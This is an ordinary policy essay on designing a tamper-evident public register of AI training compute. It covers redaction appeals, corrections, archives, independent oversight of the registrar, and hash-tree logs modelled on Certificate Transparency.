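Individuals have stronger protection in the EU. In November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down an anti-money-laundering rule that required member states to let anyone look up a company owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake. In a case from Luxembourg, the Court held that this public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went beyond what was strictly necessary. It accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands cut off public access to their registers within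 days.

The ruling protects individuals, so it shouldn't prevent a register from publishing a company's chip-hours. The ruling matters more for the decision entry, which might name the person who approved a release or the committee member who objected. Readers would usually learn enough from job titles and vote counts. The ruling would also matter if an EU country copied New York's list of developers' owners.

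Limiting access to people with a legitimate interest is a poor substitute for public access. Somebody has to decide who counts as a journalist, and a researcher who has to apply for each search can't download the whole register and look for gaps. A European compute register would do better to keep personal data out of its public entries, so that anyone can read the rest.

### Who should check what is withheld?

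Exemptions can lead to concealment even when nobody lies. If a company's lawyer is unsure whether a figure qualifies as secret, they have every reason to claim that it does unless somebody might object. US chemicals law worked this way for decades. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of companies' notices for new chemicals included confidentiality claims, and that the Environmental Protection Agency rarely challenged them. Many of the claims may have been justified, since the formula of a new chemical is often a real secret, but nobody checked enough of them to know.

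Congress tightened the rules in 2016. Companies now have to justify most claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The agency must review nearly all claims that hide the identity of a chemical on the market and at least a quarter of the others.

The Toxics Release Inventory has an even better rule for a compute register to copy. A factory can withhold the exact name of a chemical as a trade secret, but not how much it released. The factory must give the Environmental Protection Agency the name and its reasons for withholding it, and anyone can petition the agency to publish the name. The law sets a fine of $25,000, before adjustment for inflation, for a frivolous claim. In a compute register, a company might similarly be allowed to withhold the name of an unreleased model, but not how it divided its chip-hours each quarter.

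Khan wants an adjudicator for contested redactions in developers' reports. The registrar could make the first decision quickly, but that decision shouldn't be final, because the registrar may be short of staff or under political pressure. Sometimes the company and the government will both want secrecy. If officials block a model and cite national security, the developer may also want to hide what its model did in testing. Any member of the public should therefore be able to appeal to a judge, who could read the sealed text in private, as US judges already can in freedom-of-information cases.

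An appeal still depends on someone noticing the redaction. The register should always show that an entry exists, who filed it and when, and who withheld which fields on what ground. It could also publish how many fields each company redacted each quarter and how many of those redactions the reviewer rejected. A journalist could then see if a company went from withholding two fields to withholding fourteen, without learning what the fields contained.

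## Who may enter, correct or remove a record, and who must keep copies?

Someone who can edit the register's database can change a figure without leaving the visible gap that a redaction would. The safest arrangement therefore splits the work among four bodies: the filer submits entries, the registrar publishes them, an auditor checks the work of both, and an archive outside the registrar's control keeps copies.

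### What each body could do alone

A filer that can edit its published entries can replace what it said earlier, and the EU's rules don't clearly prevent this. Article 71 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires providers or their EU representatives to enter their own data in the database of high-risk systems. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, public authorities enter their own use of such systems, and other users may register voluntarily. Filers must keep their entries up to date, but the rules on the database don't mention earlier versions, deletion or how long an entry stays online. After a complaint, a company could change a system's stated purpose from "ranks job applicants" to "sorts application forms", and readers might never see the first description.

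The Commission could still add a version history, because the database isn't open yet. *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reported that it would apparently arrive in the second half of 2027. The duty to register already formally applies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, so a registrar's delay can leave filers unable to comply.

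A registrar acting alone can also delete entries, stop publishing them or reject valid filings. These actions could hurt companies as well as readers. McKernon and colleagues would require users of a frontier model to check that its developer has registered it. Under that rule, wrongly deleting an entry could cut a developer off from its customers.

An auditor with read-only access can't alter the record, but it could still approve a false figure or leak a secret. An archive could lose its copies or forge one to make the registrar look dishonest, which is a good reason to have several archives. The arrangement also has to withstand two bodies working together. If a developer and the registrar agree to lower last year's compute figure, the archive's copy will expose the change, unless the registrar also runs the archive.

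Medicine already separates some of these jobs in the network of clinical trial registries that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. WHO's *Registry criteria* make the person who registers a trial responsible for accuracy, while the registry checks that the person and the trial exist and that the entry is complete. The registry must also keep a public audit trail of changes. WHO's 2018 standards, which the campaign group TranspariMED (2018) quotes, add regular internal audits, though registries can choose whether to publish the results.

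WHO also audits the registries themselves. Its *Registry Audit* requires an audit of every new registry, and of any established registry that makes a major change to its structure or procedures. The visit takes about one working day, half of it spent on computer systems, and should include the data centre. Under WHO's *Implementation of the Standards*, registries that had not met the minimum standards by January 2019 could go on probation, and WHO would show this on its website.

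In one day, an auditor can ask who holds the passwords and whether the backups work, but can't compare thousands of entries with older copies. A compute register would be much easier to audit because it would have fewer entries. Twelve developers with ten clusters each would file 480 allocation entries a year, so an auditor could compare every one with the archive's copy. An append-only log would automate part of that work.

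### Correcting an entry

Suppose Example Labs discovers in February that it mislabelled one research team's jobs as customer traffic. It reported 10% of its chip-hours for internal research last quarter, and the true share was 15%. A correction could go like this:

1. Example Labs sends the registrar the new figures, the reason for the change and the job title of whoever approved it. It can't touch the published entry.
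2. The registrar confirms that the request comes from the company and records when it arrived.
3. The registrar publishes the correction as version 2. Version 1 stays at its own permanent address with a label saying that version 2 has replaced it.
4. The registrar's system sends version 2 to the archives the same day and alerts anyone who follows the company's entries.
5. The auditor asks for the job logs if the change exceeds a set size, such as 2% of the cluster's chip-hours.

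Readers would then see this:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 1 July to 28 September | 1 July to 28 September |
| Date published | 15 October | 9 February |
| Serving users | 15% | 10% |
| Internal research | 10% | 15% |
| Author | Example Labs, head of compliance | Example Labs, head of compliance |
| Reason | First filing | One research team's jobs labelled as customer traffic |
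| Status | Replaced | Current |

Each entry needs separate dates for the period it covers and for its publication. With only one date, a figure that a company changed in February could look as if it had been there since October. The search page should show the current version by default, but also let readers search old versions and see the whole register as it stood on any past day.

Germany's commercial register, which local courts keep, has long used a simple method to preserve outdated entries. The court enters each change under a new number and underlines the outdated entry in red, so people can still read it.

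British company law requires less. The registrar has to leave a note, but doesn't have to keep the old text on view. Better Regulation's *Regulation 64 Annotation and unique identifiers* sets out the rule for limited liability partnerships. The registrar must record when each document arrived and whether another has replaced it. If the registrar removes something, the note must describe it in general terms and give the legal power used and the date. Readers who see a note that "accounts for 2025" were removed can't compare the old profit with the new one. The registrar can also delete a note that no longer seems useful.

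The Gazette's *Removal of material from the register (3252)* explains that when the registrar removes some kinds of company documents, it must also announce the removal in the UK's official journal of public notices. A compute register could adopt the same rule with little effort, and someone who wanted to hide a removal would then have to tamper with two publications.

Since March 2024 the British registrar has been able to remove unnecessary material and improperly submitted documents without an application, according to Better Regulation's *Administrative removal of material from the register*. That power makes sense for a register with millions of companies and many junk filings, but a compute register would have few, so its registrar hardly needs a general power to delete. Annotation would usually be enough. An *Explanatory Note* to earlier British regulations describes a power to annotate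 material that appears misleading or confusing, which leaves the original in place.

### When something has to come down

Some text can't stay public. The table gives one possible set of rules for a compute register. The time limits are suggestions.

| Case | Who decides | For how long | Notice that stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The filer requests the correction, and the registrar publishes it | Nothing comes down | "Replaced by version 2 on 9 February", with the reason |
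| Unlawfully published personal data | The registrar within one working day, with an appeal to the data protection authority or a court | Permanently, for the personal data only | "One name removed from the decision-maker field on 3 May under data protection law" |
| Court order to seal | A judge | Until a date in the order, with a review at least once a year | "Two fields sealed by court order", with the court, case number and review date |
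| Security emergency | The registrar, on a signed request from the filer or a named official | 14 days, unless a judge extends it | "One field hidden on 3 June at the Commerce Department's request. Returns on 17 June." |

Honest errors are the easiest case because a wrong number does no harm once it is labelled as wrong. If the registrar made the mistake, for example by mistyping a figure, the correction should say so. Otherwise readers will blame the company.

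Personal data is harder to correct because a label doesn't undo the intrusion, but European case law protects the rest of the record fairly well. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that a former company director in Italy had no general right to have his details erased from the company register. In 2024 it held that Bulgaria's registry couldn't refuse to erase personal data merely because nobody had supplied a redacted copy, when the law had never required that data to be published. A compute registrar should therefore remove a committee member's name if a filer included it by mistake, but leave the vote, the date and the evidence in place.

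The registrar also has to tell every archive about the removal. Archives in the same country will probably delete their copies, but a copy abroad may stay online. This is a drawback of independent copies, and another reason to keep names out of public entries from the start.

Judges sometimes need to seal text, but British company law goes too far by allowing quiet alterations to the company register. A court that orders material removed can also direct that no note of the removal appear, if a note might damage the company and the company's interest outweighs everyone else's. A law on compute registers should let a judge seal the text of an entry but not hide that the entry exists. If entries are numbered consecutively, anyone can see that entry 43 is missing between 42 and 44.

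The power to hide text in an emergency would be the easiest for officials to abuse, because they would use it in a hurry and cite reasons they can't discuss. If an entry accidentally describes an unfixed way around a model's safeguards, it is sensible to hide that field for two weeks. The text should then reappear automatically, because officials rarely have much reason to restore it quickly.

In October 2001 the US Government Printing Office asked libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies. Because so many libraries had copies, the government couldn't withdraw the disc quietly. But these libraries held government publications on the government's terms, so it could still ask them to destroy their copies. An independent archive should be free to insist on a court order before destroying a record.

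### How long to keep the evidence

The AI Act sets long retention periods for private paperwork but none for the public database. New York's rule on redacted text is below for comparison.

| Material | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Copies of that documentation | EU representative of a foreign provider | The same |
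| Certificate, instructions and declaration of conformity | Importer | The same |
| Technical documentation for a general-purpose model, including training compute | EU representative of a foreign provider | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Logs that a high-risk system generates | Provider and deployer | Usually six months |
| Entries in the public database | Commission | None stated |
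| Confidential data that authorities collect | The authorities | None, and they must delete it when they no longer need it |
| Unredacted text behind a New York report | Developer | Five years |

The ten-year periods start when a system or model goes on the market or into use. They may never start for a model that a company uses only for its own research. Read literally, the rule could also let a provider throw away documents for a system it still sells in year eleven. A better rule for a compute register would count the ten years from the date a developer withdraws a model or stops using it, and would keep the public entries permanently.

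Six months would be much too short a time to keep the job logs behind an allocation figure. A company could delete its logs for 1 July on 1 January, before an auditor who comes in spring has asked for them.

The AI Act leaves each member state to decide what happens to the documentation if a provider goes bankrupt. A developer could plausibly spend billions and then fail. If the registrar already holds the evidence for each entry in a sealed file, nobody has to recover it from the liquidator.

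The authorities' duty to delete confidential data protects companies from leaks, but it could also destroy the only earlier version of a figure. An auditor could use a sealed hash of each filing to check a copy the company still holds, but couldn't recover the figure from the hash if no copies remained.

### Where to put the registrar

McKernon and colleagues want governments to oversee the registry directly and outsource as little as possible. That rules out leaving it to an industry body, but leaves open which part of government should run it.

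A ministry could set up the register fastest because it already has staff and a budget. Its minister also has to answer questions in parliament. But the minister can order officials to delete an entry, and the quick removal of CAISI's new head suggests that civil servants can do little to resist. A ministry would also be a poor choice to record its own decisions. If the Commerce Department had kept the register, it would have had to publish the entry explaining why it blocked Anthropic's models.

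The head or board members of an independent agency serve fixed terms, and the government can dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. Such an agency would be the best body to keep a register if that protection held, but it looks unreliable in the United States. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

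Secure funding doesn't make up for weak protection of a regulator's head against dismissal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, gets its money from the central bank so that Congress can't weaken it through annual budgets. But the president can dismiss its director at will. Trump dismissed the director in February 2025, and the new acting head told the central bank that the bureau wouldn't take its next instalment of funding.

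Courts are harder to pressure, and their clerks already number, date and seal documents. Germany's commercial register shows that courts can keep a public register. But court staff would struggle to spot an implausible utilisation figure, and anyone objecting to a removal would have to complain to the institution that made it. Courts are therefore better suited to settling disputes about the register than to running it.

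The legislature's auditor is another candidate to run the register. In the United States, this is the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for fifteen years and answers to Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive power to an officer it can remove, so the office could probably publish a list but might not be able to reject filings or fine companies. The office also depends on Congress for money, and in 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half. If it ran the register, somebody else would have to audit the register.

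On balance, an independent agency should run the register, the legislature's auditor should check it and judges should rule on contested removals. Where an independent agency isn't realistic, precise duties in the statute would help an ordinary regulator resist pressure from ministers. If the law requires the regulator to publish every valid filing within five working days, a minister who wants one held back has to ask an official to break the law.

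The law could fund the register through a fixed levy on filers. If the register cost $6 million a year, twelve developers would each pay $500,000, far less than the cost of a frontier training run. The law should set the amount so that companies can't bargain over it and a minister can't reduce it after an embarrassing entry.

### Copies the registrar can't reach

Official pages disappear fairly often, usually through neglect or a website redesign. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. It also found at least one broken link on 21% of government pages. Researchers at the University of North Texas reportedly found that 83% of the PDFs they had collected from US government sites in 2008 were missing by 2012. Some of those files had probably moved, but a reader with the old address wouldn't know that.

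Volunteers and libraries save some of the records that disappear. The End of Term Web Archive collects US government and military websites at the end of each presidential term, and *GovScape* (2025) has made 10 million PDFs from the archive's 2020 collection searchable. Collecting every four years works well for long-lived documents, but it would almost certainly have missed the CAISI announcement, which was online for less than a week.

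The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves pages much more often. *National and state-level datasets of United States forensic DNA databases 2001-2025* (2025) used 11,359 saved pages to rebuild a lost series of FBI statistics. The pages' poor design made this harder. The early pages had no dates, so the researchers had to use the time of each capture instead, and the pages used 169 different spellings and labels for 54 jurisdictions.

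That reconstruction worked because the FBI had put its figures on ordinary pages. Many registers show an entry only after someone types a query into a search box, so web crawlers, which mostly follow links, may miss it. There seems to be no good measurement of how much of these databases the Wayback Machine captures.

A saved web page can look complete and still lack something that was on the live page. *PixelConfig* (2026) compared live websites with their latest Wayback Machine copies, looking for a tracking script from Meta. The copies lacked about 51% of the live scripts in a sample of popular sites and 40% in a sample of health sites. Blocking by the websites did not seem to be the main cause. These percentages are for scripts and should not be applied to database entries in a register.

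A compute register should therefore offer its whole contents for anyone to download, as PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, already does. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) tested a program that spots new research topics, using a copy of PubMed frozen on 18 August 2026, with 1,334 files and almost 40 million records. The list of files was hashed and timestamped to show later which version had been used. When the program was run again with PubMed's later updates, it picked the same twenty topics, but eight of them changed rank. Even routine updates can change a result slightly, so it matters which version someone used.

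Copying the register once isn't enough, because some filings arrive late. Three months after June 2025 ended, PubMed had 97.9% of the records it now has for that month. With 480 allocation entries a year, a compute register would fit in a file small enough to email, so a university could download it every night.

Even nightly downloads would miss the original version of an entry posted at nine and changed at noon. The registrar's system should send every new version to the archives as soon as it is published, without anyone having to approve it. The national archive should come first because it has permanent staff and a legal duty to preserve records. But it belongs to the same government as the registrar, and that government may be able to replace its head. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US National Archives and put his secretary of state in temporary charge.

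At least one copy should therefore go to a university or library in another country. The Internet Archive is a useful extra, but a cyberattack took it offline for days in October 2024.

The archive should store records as plain tables or text files, which will probably still open in thirty years, because files that need the registrar's own software may not. Each company, site and model should have a permanent identifier, which would avoid the problem of the FBI's 169 labels. The archive should also keep each quarter's form and definitions, so that later readers can tell whether a reported fall in "autonomous research" is real or results from a narrower definition.

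A copy preserves only the entries that have already been made. Even a complete archive of CAISI's reports, for example, would contain nothing about models released after the reports are said to have stopped. The law could reduce this problem by making developers file with the registrar and an archive at the same time, so that new entries would still reach the archive if a minister closed the registrar's website. But if the legislature repealed the duty to file, or nobody enforced it, the archive would soon stop receiving new entries.

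## How can an outsider tell that an entry has been changed?

Suppose an archive's copy of an entry gives 8 × 10^26 operations for one of Example Labs' models, while the registrar's website gives 2 × 10^26. A reader can see that somebody changed the figure, but not whether the registrar lowered it or the archive forged its copy. With an append-only log, the registrar regularly publishes one short number that depends on every entry in the register, and anyone who saved that number can later use it to test whether a copy is genuine.

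### Hashes

The short number is a hash, which a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the most common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single comma in the file changes about half the bits of the hash, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

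A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a reader check that old entries are still the same without having yesterday's file. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, until a single hash called the root is left. If the registrar instead hashed the whole register every evening, the hash would change whenever a company filed something new, so a reader would need yesterday's file to check the old entries.

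### A tree of eight entries

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that gives a number from 0 to 96. The hash takes an entry's compute figure in units of 10^25 operations, multiplies it by 31, adds 5, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Entry 3 lists 8 × 10^26 operations, or 80 units. That gives 80 × 31 + 5 = 2,485, and the remainder is 60.

To combine two hashes, we add three times the left one to seven times the right one, divide by 97 and again keep the remainder. Entries 3 and 4 have the hashes 60 and 82, so the sum is 180 + 574 = 754 and their combined hash is the remainder, 75.

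The last column of the table shows what happens if someone lowers entry 3 to 2 × 10^26.

| Covers | Original hash | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 (1.2 × 10^26) | 86 | 86 |
| Entry 2 (2.6 × 10^26) | 35 | 35 |
| Entry 3 (8.0 × 10^26) | 60 | 43 (changed) |
| Entry 4 (1.5 × 10^26) | 82 | 82 |
| Entry 5 (3.3 × 10^26) | 58 | 58 |
| Entry 6 (4.1 × 10^26) | 15 | 15 |
| Entry 7 (2.4 × 10^26) | 70 | 70 |
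| Entry 8 (6.1 × 10^26) | 53 | 53 |
| Entries 1–2 | 18 | 18 |
| Entries 3–4 | 75 | 24 (changed) |
| Entries 5–6 | 85 | 85 |
| Entries 7–8 | 96 | 96 |
| Entries 1–4 | 94 | 28 (changed) |
| Entries 5–8 | 54 | 54 |
| Root (all eight) | 78 | 74 (changed) |

Changing entry 3 changes four of the fifteen hashes, its own and the three above it. A reader who saved only the root, 78, can tell that these are no longer the same eight entries.

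### Checking with a few hashes

A journalist who has a copy of entry 3 and the root can check that the entry belongs in the register without seeing the other seven. She hashes her copy and gets 60. The registrar, or anyone else with the full register, sends her three hashes: 82 for entry 4, 18 for entries 1–2 and 54 for entries 5–8. Combining 60 with 82 gives 75, combining 18 with 75 gives 94, and combining 94 with 54 gives 78, which matches the root.

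This proof grows by one hash each time the register doubles in size. For a register of a million entries, it contains about 20 hashes, because doubling 20 times from a single entry gives 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the proof takes 640 bytes.

A similar proof shows that the register has only grown. Suppose it had four entries and the root 94 last week, and has eight entries and the root 78 this week. The registrar sends one hash, 54, for the four new entries. Combining 94 with 54 gives 78, so the first four entries are the same as last week.

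The number of hashes needed to prove that a tree extends an earlier one depends on the sizes of the two trees. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses a tree of seven entries as its example. Proving that this tree extends an earlier tree of four entries takes one hash, while proving that it extends a tree of six takes three. For a tree of a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes.

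If the registrar had lowered entry 3 during the week, the new root would be 74. To hide the change, the registrar would have to find a hash that combines with last week's 94 to give 74. This is easy with the toy hash, because 95 works (3 × 94 + 7 × 95 = 947, which leaves a remainder of 74). With SHA-256, the registrar would have to guess among roughly 10^77 possibilities.

A compute register with 480 allocation entries a year has little need for such compact proofs, because any reader can download everything and recompute the root in under a second. The tree is still useful for sealed entries, because it lets the registrar prove that a sealed filing is in the register without opening it or any of its neighbours.

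Companies can still correct mistakes, because a corrected version goes in as a new entry and leaves the old hashes alone.

### Signatures and dates

The registrar should use a secret digital key to sign each root, along with the date and the number of entries. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without a signature, the registrar could deny having published a root that a reader had saved. If the register later fails to produce a signed root, the reader's copy is evidence that the registrar can't plausibly disown.

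Filers should sign their entries too. Otherwise a registrar that wanted to embarrass a company could make up a filing and log it perfectly.

The registrar chooses the date on each root it signs, so it could backdate one. An outside timestamping service makes this harder. It receives the root, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the entries. The timestamp proves that the root existed by that time.

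Timestamps are weaker if a company uses them privately. Example Labs could timestamp two documents, one saying that internal research took 10% of its chip-hours and another saying 15%, and a year later produce whichever suited it. In a public log, both documents would be visible, and the company would have to explain why they differ.

### Two versions of the same register

A dishonest registrar could pass all these checks by keeping two complete trees. In one, entry 3 says 8 × 10^26 and the root is 78. In the other, it says 2 × 10^26 and the root is 74. If foreign readers always get the first tree and domestic readers the second, every proof and signature will pass for both groups. This is called a split view, and the readers will discover it only if they compare roots.

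Certificate logs use the same method for websites. Their inventors, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, described the logs as "untrusted" and at first expected people to catch a split view easily by comparing roots. The later *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) is more cautious. In it, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write that until better mechanisms exist, it is "necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party". They call the exchange of roots among readers "gossip" and leave it to further research.

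Privacy is part of the difficulty on the web, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. A compute register can avoid this problem by letting readers download the whole register. Newspapers, universities and AI companies could each post the latest root they received, and a script could compare them.

Witnesses do the same job more reliably. A witness is an independent party that countersigns each new root, and it works like this:

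1. The registrar sends the witness the new root and a proof that the new tree extends the last one.
2. The witness checks the proof against the last root it signed.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root and forgets the old one. If not, it refuses and publishes both roots.
4. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If readers require signatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With three signatures required out of five, one dishonest witness could make a split view possible if the registrar shows one tree to two of the honest witnesses and a different tree to the other two. Requiring four out of five raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed to three, but the registrar then can't get a root accepted while two witnesses are offline. A short delay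 is harmless for a register that changes a few times a day at most, so four out of five seems better.

A witness doesn't need to read the entries or know anything about AI, so its signature isn't evidence that the figures are correct. The job is cheap enough for a university, a newspaper and the legislature's auditor to do it alongside the archives that keep copies. At least two of the five witnesses should be abroad, so that one government can't pressure four of them.

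### How website certificates got public logs

Certificate Transparency is the best-known large system built this way. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. Any trusted authority could vouch for any website, a weakness that led Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to compare the certificate authority system to a castle with 150 doors.

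In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and many other sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to spy on people, mostly in Iran. Chrome exposed the attack because it had a special check for Google's certificates. Most website owners had no way to find out that a false certificate existed for their site.

Laurie, Langley and Kasper, all at Google, published their specification in June 2013. It gives log operators a few strict duties, and most would suit a compute registrar:

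- When an authority submits a valid certificate, the log must immediately return a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
- The log must keep that promise, and regularly sign its new root.
- It must keep the whole chain of signatures that shows who issued the certificate.
- It must not put any conditions on downloading its data or passing it on.

A receipt would protect an AI developer whose filing never appears. If the developer is willing to complain, it would also expose a registrar that holds a filing back because a minister dislikes it.

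A log is allowed a delay before it adds an entry, and it may also show a slightly old root. According to version 2.0, a false certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice the permitted delay before outsiders can find it. A compute registrar with one day to add an entry could hide it for up to two days.

Because of the rule against conditions, outsiders now routinely copy logs. When McPherrin (2024) described plans for new logs at Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, an employee of the monitoring company Censys replied that the company expected to finish copying the largest test log within days.

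Outsiders have used these logs to catch serious mistakes. In September 2015, Google found that Thawte, a subsidiary of the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never asked for. Symantec called it an internal test, and its first audit found 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more by searching the logs, and Symantec eventually reported more than 2,600. After further problems in 2017, browser makers phased out their trust in Symantec's certificates.

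But a public log only helps if somebody reads it. From February 2024, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had failed. A government shouldn't rely on journalists to read a compute register, so the auditor should have a duty to read it.

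### When a log goes wrong

Browser makers keep lists of the certificate logs they accept and remove logs that break their rules. Aviator, one of Google's own logs, lost its place in 2016 after failing to add certificates in time. In 2020 attackers broke into a server holding the signing key for a log run by DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and the company shut that log down. A year later, a single flipped bit damaged an entry in another DigiCert log of about 65 million entries. Outside monitors noticed that the entries' combined hash no longer matched the signed root, and the log stopped accepting new certificates.

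The flipped bit is good evidence that the method detects tiny changes in practice. There is less evidence about deliberate tampering, because no operator seems to have been caught rewriting a log to hide a certificate. Perhaps the threat of detection has deterred operators, or perhaps few had much to gain. A government that wants to lower an embarrassing figure has a stronger motive to tamper than a log operator does.

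Browser makers also have two powers that nobody has over a compute register. Chrome has refused new certificates without log receipts since 2018, so a certificate authority that doesn't log its certificates soon loses its customers. A cloud provider could similarly refuse to host a model with no receipt for its release entry, but nobody could refuse an unlogged allocation of chips that a company uses for its own research. Browser makers can also replace a bad log with a competing one, whereas a compute register has a single registrar appointed by law.

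The technical standards are still changing. Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency replaced the 2013 specification, but both are labelled experimental and the web still largely runs on the older one. In March, *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) announced a design that lets readers fetch a log as ordinary static files. C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API* specifies the reading side and leaves certificate submission unchanged. Static files would suit a small registrar because they are cheap to host and easy to copy.

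Even so, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that several large issuers, including DigiCert and GoDaddy, were still using older logs in April. The draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) would build the public log into the certificate itself and leave room for outside witnesses to countersign, making them part of the normal system.

### Standards for other kinds of record

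A government wouldn't have to adapt the certificate standard by itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a company signs a statement about a product, such as a piece of software, and an independent service records it in a log.

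One such statement could be "Example-4.1 took 1.9 × 10^26 operations to train." The SCITT architecture became an official IETF document in June 2026. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the companion interface for sending statements to a log, was still a draft in May, so a registrar that adopted SCITT today would be an early user.

Such a log can have special legal status in the European Union. Regulation 2024/1183 defines an electronic ledger as a sequence of records that protects their integrity and chronological order. A court can't refuse to consider such a ledger merely because it is electronic. If the ledger is "qualified", which requires a provider that a national authority supervises, its records are also legally presumed to be unaltered and in the right order unless someone proves otherwise.

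A qualified ledger must make any later change "immediately detectable". The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2025/2531 de la Comisión* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets providers do this by linking records with hash lists or hash trees, using hashes of at least 256 bits, or by relying on qualified timestamps. Users must sign what they submit. A provider that plans to close must give its supervisor three months' notice.

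For a compute register, though, the presumption could protect a dishonest registrar. The rules don't require a qualified ledger to be public or to have outside witnesses. If a registrar showed different people different versions of its ledger, a court would start by presuming that the version in front of it was sound. A reader who had seen the other version could respond with a saved root signed by the registrar, so readers should save those roots even when the ledger is qualified. No company seems to offer a qualified ledger yet.

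### Blockchains and newspapers

The EU's rules also allow blockchains, which use hashes in much the same way as a log. In a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, thousands of computers keep copies and follow a procedure for agreeing on which entries to add next. The procedure is useful when nobody is in charge, but a compute register doesn't need it because the law already puts someone in charge.

A registrar could still publish its daily root on a public blockchain. This costs little and makes a split view difficult, because everyone can look up the same root. The entries themselves shouldn't go there, since nobody could remove a name that a company had included by mistake.

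Blockchains can change too if enough of the people who run them agree. In 2016 most Ethereum users openly accepted a software change that reversed a theft worth more than $50 million. A private blockchain offers less protection, because if one ministry owns all its computers, the minister can have every copy rewritten.

The low-tech alternative is to print the root. Surety, an American timestamping company, began publishing a weekly hash in the classified pages of the *New York Times* in 1995. To change an old record without detection, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it. A printed official gazette would work the same way, but many gazettes are now only online, where a government that wants to change the register may also be able to change the gazette.

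| Method | What a reader checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The new root against a saved one | The registrar can run two versions |
| Signed log with witnesses | The witnesses' signatures | Witnesses may collude or go offline |
| Qualified EU ledger | The provider's status and signature | It need not be public or have witnesses |
| Root in a public blockchain | The root recorded that day | Readers need the right software, and the chain has to survive |
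| Root in a printed newspaper | The page in a library | It is slow, and someone must type in the number |

A compute register would do best with a signed log, five witnesses and the log's root hash printed in a newspaper once a week. The newspaper protects against failures in the digital parts, such as stolen keys or witnesses that have all stopped checking the log. A blockchain would add little to this setup.

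### Committing to a secret figure

Hashes can also protect a figure that the public isn't allowed to see yet. Suppose the register publishes allocation figures after a six-month delay, and Example Labs used 14% of its chip-hours for internal research this quarter. If the company publishes the hash of "14%" now, it can't claim later that the figure was 9%, because "9%" has a different hash.

Unfortunately, everyone else can now work out the figure, because there are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, and a competitor can hash them all and see which one matches. A more exact figure doesn't help much. If the entry gave chip-hours out of a total of 216 million, an ordinary laptop could try every whole number within a few minutes.

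The solution is a salt, a long random number that the company adds to the figure before hashing it:

1. Example Labs generates a random salt of 256 bits and keeps it secret.
2. It joins the salt to the text "internal research, July to September, 14%" and publishes the hash of the combination.
3. Six months later it publishes the salt and the text.
4. Anyone can hash the two together and check that the result matches the old entry.

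A competitor would now have to guess the salt as well as the percentage, which is hopeless. The company can't cheat either, because it would have to find another salt that makes "9%" give the same hash.

The filer could still claim to have lost the salt when the disclosure date comes. The law should make it give the salt and the figure to the registrar under seal when it files, and to the auditor as well, in case the registrar loses them. Each field also needs its own salt, because publishing a shared salt to reveal the safety share would let readers guess the research share too.

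The same problem affects the hash tree. To prove that entry 3 was in the register, the registrar had to hand over the hash of entry 4. If entry 4 were sealed and contained a guessable number without a salt, the recipient could work out its contents from that hash. Sealed entries therefore need salts before they go into the tree.

Salts also make lawful removals easier. If the tree contains only a salted hash of a person's name, the registrar can delete the name and the salt and leave the hash in place. The old roots stay valid, and nobody can use the hash to guess the name. European data protection authorities might still object to keeping the hash.

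### What a log can't show

A log preserves false figures as faithfully as true ones, so someone still has to check the chips, bills and job logs.

Readers can use a log to check whether a copy of a deleted entry is genuine, though they can't use it to recover the entry itself. If the registrar deletes entry 3 and an anonymous stranger emails a copy to a newspaper, the newspaper can hash the copy, combine that hash with three others, and compare the result with the saved root. If the two match, the copy is genuine, whoever sent it.

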